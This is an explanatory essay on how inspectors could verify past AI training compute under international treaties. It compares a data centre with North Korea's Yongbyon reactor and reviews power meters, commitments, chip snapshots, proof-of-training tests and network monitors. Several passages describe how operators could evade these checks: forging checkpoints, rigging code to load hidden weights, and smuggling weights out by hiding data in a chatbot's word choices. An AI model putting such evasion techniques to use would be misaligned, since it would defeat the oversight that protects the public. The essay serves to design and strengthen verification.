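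At their peak rate, the 20,000 chips in the example could perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the A100 results applied to these chips, a fraction of 0.41 would be 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the whole gap, and a fraction of 0.059 would be about 9 × 10²⁴. But the extra checks include rerunning the declared work, which inspectors can't do once the operator has deleted the records of that work.

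A record with more frequent power readings would be more useful. During training, all the chips compute and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same researchers, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of one percent. Of the eight ways of hiding the rhythm that the researchers tried, only extreme variation in the work per step was effective, and over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of those runs. In small-scale tests, training this way took roughly two to four times as much computing.

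These results come from simulated power data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. The method would also show when training took place, but not which model was trained. The readings would be easy to store, since 90 days at two readings a second produces under 16 million numbers, which fit on a memory stick. The obstacle is that someone the operator doesn't control must have installed the meter beforehand. An ordinary meter that stores hourly totals wouldn't work, because the totals average out the rhythm.

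Cloud bills show who rented chips and for how long. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, the gap's 43 million chip-hours would cost about $86 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the gap would be less than one percent of that total. An auditor who saw only the total could easily miss it. Itemised bills would be much better evidence, but a customer can split a run between several providers, and Baker and colleagues note that companies can forge financial documents. Forgery is riskier when employees can report it.

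### Weights, checkpoints and abilities

A violator who deletes the log will probably keep the model, since that was the purpose of the training. If inspectors obtained its weights, they could test what it can do and estimate how much computing went into it. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in the gap would be enough to train a model with 400 billion parameters (individual weights) on about 26 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it processes in training). Inspectors could count the parameters, but they couldn't work out the number of tokens from the size of the file, which would be the same after 13 trillion tokens and half the computing. The number of tokens is the uncertain term in this formula, as the capacity factor was in Albright's formula for the reactor's plutonium.

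Checkpoints are stronger evidence because inspectors can test them. If inspectors also have the code and data, they can repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training and see whether one checkpoint leads to the next. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might fake results it never computed, so inspectors would need further tests to detect this. A successful check shows only that the declared run took place, not that the operator trained nothing else. A violator would withhold the checkpoints from the forbidden run and could easily hide them. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the example model take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single drive.

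Anyone with ordinary access can test a released model without further help from its developer, but its abilities are a poor guide to the computing used to train it. Radar Digital reports figures from Kaplan in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, although they were almost equally good at the basic task of predicting text. The improvement came from later training, which can add a lot of ability without building a new model from scratch.

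Outside estimates have gone wrong for this reason. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, published an article that treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic then told him that it was not, according to a passage quoted by Willison. After Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov halved his estimate of the computing behind some of the Claude Opus models, from what 50,000 H100s could supply to what 25,000 could. An error of a factor of two could change the answer in the example, where 6 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ lie on different sides of the old US threshold. Outsiders cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally.

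### Satellite images and staff

Satellites can show when a data centre was built, how large it is, and often whether its cooling is working. The 28 megawatts in the example is roughly the heat output of the 5 MWe reactor. An image of a running site does not show what the site produced, and the same was true of the reactor's steam plume. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because operators can disguise a data centre, put it underground or spread the training over many smaller sites.

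Staff can explain what a run was for, which no meter or bill can. Baker and colleagues counted the people listed as contributors to three well-known models:

| Model | Listed contributors |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 1,254 |

The lists probably leave out others who might notice a violation, such as data centre technicians. If each of 287 people had an independent one percent chance of revealing a secret run, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 94 percent, compared with 18 percent for a group of 20. People don't decide independently, since one threat can silence them all, and a violator would choose a small and loyal group. AI systems are also taking over more of the engineering work, so future projects may need fewer people. Inspectors could use interviews soon, without new technology, but would find it hard to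 judge what silence meant. Interviews seldom yield exact quantities, although a witness who named the right cluster and month could tell inspectors where to look.

### Whether chips keep traces of past work

Transistors age with use. When one stays in the same state for a long time, the voltage at which it switches shifts slightly. In SRAM, a fast type of memory built into many chips, this makes a cell that has long held a zero more likely to start up as a one, and vice versa.

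Researchers can use this to detect secondhand chips sold as new. *Silicon Dating* (2020) tested aged devices after six weeks without power, during which transistors partly recover, and the test's accuracy fell by only about seven percent. *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning* (2023) goes further and estimates how long devices in real use have been running.

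Recovering information about what a chip did is harder but sometimes possible. In *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs* (2022), researchers stored an image in six commercial memory chips while the chips aged, then recovered part of it from how the memory cells started up. *Pentimento* (2023) found that cloud FPGAs, chips that customers can rewire, keep faint traces of an earlier user's data, though not permanently.

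These experiments used memory chips, embedded devices and FPGAs, and no published study appears to have tried the same on AI accelerators. Accelerators would probably retain less, because an AI chip in training continually overwrites its fast memory, so few cells would hold one value long enough to preserve it. The memory chips in the experiments held one image for a long time.

Inspectors could more plausibly estimate the chips' total use, but as with the reactor's graphite, they would get only a total without dates. To detect ninety hidden days in three years of running, they would have to measure that total with an error smaller than about eight percent. They would also need to know how long the chips had spent on permitted work, and the operator deleted those records.

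### How the data centre compares with the reactor

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) expected AI verification to share several difficulties with nuclear verification, including well-resourced adversaries, sensitive information and inventories of items that also have civilian uses. Baker thought states would be less willing to accept costly inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons unless they came to take AI's dangers more seriously. He and colleagues later adapted a framework used by the IAEA. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The following comparison with Yongbyon does not come from any of these works or from Scher and Thiergart.

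| | 5 MWe reactor | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on past production | Thermal power and running time | Number of chips and running time |
| Trace in the product | Isotopes in each rod show its exposure | Weights show a model's size but not how long it trained |
| Trace in the equipment | Isotope ratios in the graphite | Transistor ageing, apparently untested on AI chips |
| Information that gives the traces meaning | Each rod's position in the core | Code, data and the order of checkpoints |
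| Time needed to remove the evidence | About a month | Possibly minutes |
| Copies | None, since each rod is unique | As many as anyone makes |

The most important difference is that a reactor produces evidence whether or not its operators want it to. North Korea's operators could not make plutonium without also making caesium-137 and changing the boron in the graphite. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that no comparable methods exist for detecting harmful outcomes from AI systems in advance. Comparable methods are also largely lacking for establishing what training took place in the past. Computing has physical effects, such as heat and power use, but they mostly vanish unless somebody measures them at the time.

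An operator could also erase a log before anyone outside knew it was at risk, whereas the 1994 unloading took weeks, long enough for the Security Council to object. The deletion would not prove much, because many innocent operators would also have gaps in their logs from routinely clearing old ones to save storage or protect secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, as nuclear safeguards do.

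Inspectors would learn less from finding a model's weights than from finding plutonium. They can subtract a kilogram of plutonium in a sealed store from the amount they think a reactor made, because that kilogram can't also be somewhere else. Weights can be copied, so even if the owner deletes the ones inspectors found, a second copy may exist on another drive.

After a deletion, inspectors would be in roughly the same position as analysts of the 1989 shutdown. Chip counts, power bills and images could show that the operator had the means to train a large model, but not that it had trained one. A witness or a surviving checkpoint might show that it had, but inspectors could not count on finding either.

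The ease of copying logs also helps inspectors. Nobody could have kept a duplicate of a fuel rod in Vienna, but an operator can send identical copies of a compute log to several holders on the day it is written. If the original is later deleted, the record survives as long as the operator has no control over those holders. The copies will still be false if the original was, however, whereas the isotopes in a fuel rod would have been very hard to fake.

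## Securing computing records before a dispute

If inspectors had put selected fuel rods under seal in 1994, the evidence would have been safe while governments argued over when to measure it. An operator can similarly secure a compute log by depositing proof of its contents with an outsider on the day the log is written.

### How a commitment works

A cryptographic commitment relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a code of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same code, and changing one letter in the file produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code, or to work back from the code to the file.

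An operator could use it like this:

1. At midnight it closes the day's log, adds a random number and computes the code.
2. It sends the code to an outside holder, who records the time of arrival.
3. It copies the code into the next day's log, so that each code also depends on all the earlier ones.
4. In a dispute, inspectors ask for a log, compute its code again and compare the two.

The random number stops the holder from guessing a likely log, computing its code and checking for a match.

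If the operator has altered the log, it no longer matches the holder's code. If the operator has deleted the log, the holder has a code that matches no file. If the operator never sent a code, there is a gap in the dates of the holder's codes. The code can't restore a deleted log, so inspectors would know that a record had existed and when, but not which jobs it listed.

### Snapshots taken by the chips

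Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed having AI chips make the records themselves. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) would pause the chip, copy the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory to the operator's storage, and compute a hash of the copy. If the timing were predictable, the operator could swap in other weights just before each snapshot. The hash would stay in memory that only the firmware can write to, or go to a server that the inspectors trust. If it went to a server, the chip could not resume work until the server confirmed receipt. The operator would keep the weights.

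Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, reading the stored hashes and looking for signs of tampering. Suppose an operator with 200,000 chips uses 20,000 of them for a secret 90-day run. At Shavit's example rate of one snapshot every ten days, nearly all of the 20,000 would hold at least one hash from that run. Inspectors who examined 22 chips would have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one that was used in the run, and examining 44 would raise the chance to 99 percent.

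Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors worldwide would have a 90 percent chance of catching any run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. The estimate assumes a world stock equivalent to 30 million H100 chips. For the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI now estimates, the same formula gives about 155 inspectors. By comparison, the IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

Shavit acknowledged weaknesses in the proposal. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and a government with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its firmware. The firmware also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. These exemptions may be the most serious weakness, because a violator would use the exempt chips. In 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant monitoring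 such schemes need did not yet exist.

### Linking a snapshot to a training run

Inspectors learn little from a hash of some weights unless they can connect it to a particular training run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests for this, which they called proof-of-training-data. The operator hands over a transcript of the run containing the data, code, settings and ordered checkpoints.

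Before training starts, the operator has to compute the run's random seed from a hash of the dataset. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single bit of the data changes the whole order. This makes it very hard to invent a harmless dataset afterwards that would produce the weights the operator already has.

Another test works because a language model does slightly better on text it has just been trained on. The effect is strongest at the next checkpoint and then fades. Inspectors can therefore test each checkpoint on a sample of the text that the operator says was used in training just before it. If a checkpoint looks suspicious, they repeat the training that supposedly produced it.

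The researchers tested this mainly on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. By testing one percent of the data, they could detect invented checkpoints. They could also detect a transcript that combined two different runs. They estimated that the new tests took 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated training.

The tests can miss a modest amount of undeclared data if the operator adds it in only a few places. They also don't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model generates much of its training material during training, so nobody can fix the data order in advance. This is a serious gap because later training, which adds much to a model's abilities, often uses reinforcement learning.

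### Whether the record was true when written

An operator can commit to a false compute log as easily as to a true one. North Korea's basket records had the same limit. If the reactor's operators had left a signed copy of the basket list with the IAEA every evening, they could not have exchanged channel numbers later, but they could still have written down the wrong channel in the first place.

Inspectors can test a training record by repeating parts of the run. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer first commits to its checkpoints, and a random draw then decides which segments the verifier repeats. The draw comes second so that the trainer can't prepare only the segments that will be checked, which is also why the IAEA wanted to choose the fuel rods itself.

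If a share *s* of the run is fake and the verifier repeats *k* segments, the chance of missing the fraud is at most:

chance of passing = (1 − s)ᵏ

The researchers tested this with ten segments per run:

| Share of the run that was fake | Predicted to pass, at most | Passed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | None |

The tests exceeded the prediction partly by chance, but in one case the verifier repeated a segment that was only partly fake and still accepted it. Chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches, and the mismatch in this segment was within the tolerance. A verifier would need to repeat 29 segments to catch 95 percent of runs that are one-tenth fake.

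The researchers also tried to detect fraud from statistics that the trainer reported for each step, without repeating any training. Their detectors did barely better than chance at spotting fake runs that copied the statistics of real ones.

The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as training the model again, mostly because the verifier trained a reference model for comparison. Repeating the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. But the models had at most 500,000 parameters, and the researchers did not build the ledger that would hold the commitments. They also warn that if the trainer learns during the run which segments the verifier has drawn, it can fake everything after the last one.

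In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a system on much larger language models, with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. A program running alongside the training adds a signed entry to a chain for every update of the weights. Each entry contains codes for the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the update. The program also repeats about one percent of the updates, chosen at random. If it chooses each update independently, it has a 95 percent chance of repeating at least one false update in a run that contains 300. For comparison, the GPT-2 run in the 2023 experiments had 18,000 updates.

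Training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long with this system. The system also reliably caught undeclared extra data, which the statistical tests of Choi and colleagues did not. However, the practical version works only if the trainer cannot forge or alter the signing program, which runs on the trainer's own machines. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers submitting results to a public leaderboard, the use Liu and Sharma had in mind, but it is hard to rely on when the trainer is a government with skilled hackers.

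Repeating the training can also mislead inspectors if the operator has rigged the code. Baker and colleagues describe code that appears to train a model but actually loads finished weights hidden in the data. They also warn that an operator might overstate its work by claiming to have run a job more often than it did or by listing calculations it never made. This would especially help an operator hiding a run, because the overstated work would account for the chip-hours that the secret run used.

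### Comparing the log with independent readings

Inspectors therefore also need a measurement that the operator did not produce. Power readings are one option, but the limits that Kimpson and colleagues calculated from them hold only if the declared work really ran, which a power meter can't confirm. Inspectors need both methods because rerunning samples of the declared work shows that it was real, while power readings limit what else the chips could have done.

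The same research shows why inspectors need to know the details of the declared work. On an A100 chip, the energy per operation varied 13.5-fold with the number format and almost twofold with the numbers being multiplied. If inspectors could also be sure that any hidden work used the same 16-bit format as the declared work, the worst case would fall from 1.16 times the machine's capacity to 0.66, which is still a very loose limit.

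Network traffic could provide a more detailed record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device computes hashes of all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of that signal, so the operator can check that the device sends nothing else. The operator has to keep the original data. Inspectors later choose hashes at random, and the operator supplies the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work.

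With this device, the operator no longer decides what goes into the record. Inspectors would also need few checks. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding a false one, however much traffic there is.

The device can't detect a computation whose results stay inside the building. It is meant to stop results from leaving, but some data could still get out. A chatbot's answers are partly random, and an operator could hide other data in the choice of words. In the worst case, the operator of a data centre with 200,000 chips could smuggle out 40 megabits a second, enough to move the 800 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example in less than two days. The designers think operators could close most of this leak by making the models' answers exactly repeatable. They have simulated parts of the device in software but have not built it.

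### Outside copies and secrecy

Inspectors can recover a deleted log only if someone other than the operator holds a copy. To keep that copy secret, the operator could encrypt the log, give it to several holders and split the key among them, so that reading it would require, for example, any three of five holders to combine their parts of the key.

Outside copies also make it more suspicious when every copy of a record is missing. If three holders each lose one percent of their files by accident, independently of one another, the chance that all three lose a given file is about one in a million, so an innocent explanation is hard to believe.

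This works well for job logs, which are small and not very revealing. Weights are what a developer most wants to protect from theft, so it is more realistic for outsiders to hold only the hashes while the operator keeps the files. Inspectors would notice if the operator deleted a checkpoint, but they could not recover it.

The strongest secrecy objection is to the later checks. Scher and Thiergart note that repeating a job requires access to its code. In some of the situations where governments might want an AI agreement, they write, that code could be among their most sensitive information, comparable to the location of nuclear weapons. They propose using a data centre that both sides trust to repeat the job and report only whether it matched. The two sides would still have to agree on hardware that neither had tampered with.

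Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this, because they let an operator prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that each training step used the data and weights the operator had committed to. The operator can combine these proofs into one certificate for the whole run. But the proofs are slow to produce. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 400 billion parameters would need up to 11 hours per update.

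Another option is to use chips with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even from the machine's owner. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the versions then available for AI chips did not support jobs spread over several chips, so they could not be used to verify a large training run.

These objections are much weaker against the commitments themselves. A hash reveals almost nothing, so operators could start depositing hashes now and leave the argument about access for later. Baker and colleagues add that saved programs could deter cheating even while the checks are unreliable, because inspectors could re-examine the programs once methods improve.

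### What the law requires developers to keep

Current law requires much less. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering training compute. Its Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose models to document how long training took and what computing resources it used, such as the number of operations. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation. If the developer is based outside the EU, its representative there must keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market.

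But the developer calculates that total itself, and the Annex does not require the job logs behind it. The duty applies to models placed on the EU market, so it would not cover one that a government trained and kept secret. Article 19 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but those logs record how the system operates, not how the developer trained it.

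California's SB 53 uses training compute only to decide which developers it covers, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It requires a developer that removes secrets from a document it has to publish to keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 and before later amendments, required developers to keep safety test results for as long as a model was in use, plus five years. Neither retention rule covers compute logs.

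### When records are missing

An agreement would have to specify what happens when an operator can't produce a record. Baker and colleagues mention that inspectors could treat the failure to cooperate as a separate violation or presume that the operator broke the underlying rule. Shavit leans towards the presumption, treating refusal as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit. Making the failure a separate violation is safer, because Iraq's missing records showed how badly a presumption of guilt can mislead. Inspectors would then only have to show that the operator was required to supply the record and didn't.

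This works only if someone quickly notices that records are missing. Baker and colleagues suggest giving each chip a counter that can only go up, so that comparing the count with the surviving records would reveal a deletion. Chips could also restrict their functions if they received no confirmation that a record had arrived.

Six days after its warning in 1994, the IAEA found that it had lost the chance to select rods. With AI, the time available depends on the number of chips. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example need about 15 days for a run of 10²⁵ operations, but 200,000 chips could finish it in about 35 hours. Weekly deposits would therefore be too slow for the largest operators. Even with daily deposits, inspectors would need authority to act within hours, without waiting for governments to meet.

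Such short deadlines make it more likely that operators will be punished for accidents. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 chips suffered 419 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, an operator with 20,000 chips would have nearly ten interruptions a day. If each one left a gap in the log and every gap counted as a violation, even an honest operator could not comply.

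A fixed allowance for gaps in the records would not solve this for large operators. One percent of the chip-hours of 200,000 chips amounts to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations a year, enough for a forbidden training run. The pattern of the gaps is more informative than their total, because accidental failures are mostly scattered over different chips and days, whereas a large training run normally needs thousands of connected chips at the same time for weeks.

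The checks on training records make mistakes too. Nguyen and colleagues wrongly rejected 4.4 percent of honest runs for one of their three types of model, and none for the other two. Some of the errors came from the verifier's reference model. When the researchers trained a new one and repeated the segments, they found no false rejections. A failed check should therefore be followed by a second one with a new reference model before anyone declares a violation.

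Honest operators may also be unable to account for all their chip-hours because they use their chips inefficiently. Baker and colleagues report that use ranges from under one percent of a chip's capacity to around 90 percent. They suggest that inspectors base their estimates on the level of use that is achievable in practice and help operators reach it.

If an operator loses its own log but can recover it from an outside holder, the loss does no lasting harm, and a rule could treat it as a fault to repair. If every copy is missing for the same large group of chips over the same weeks, the operator should have to account for those chips in some other way, or stop using them until it has.
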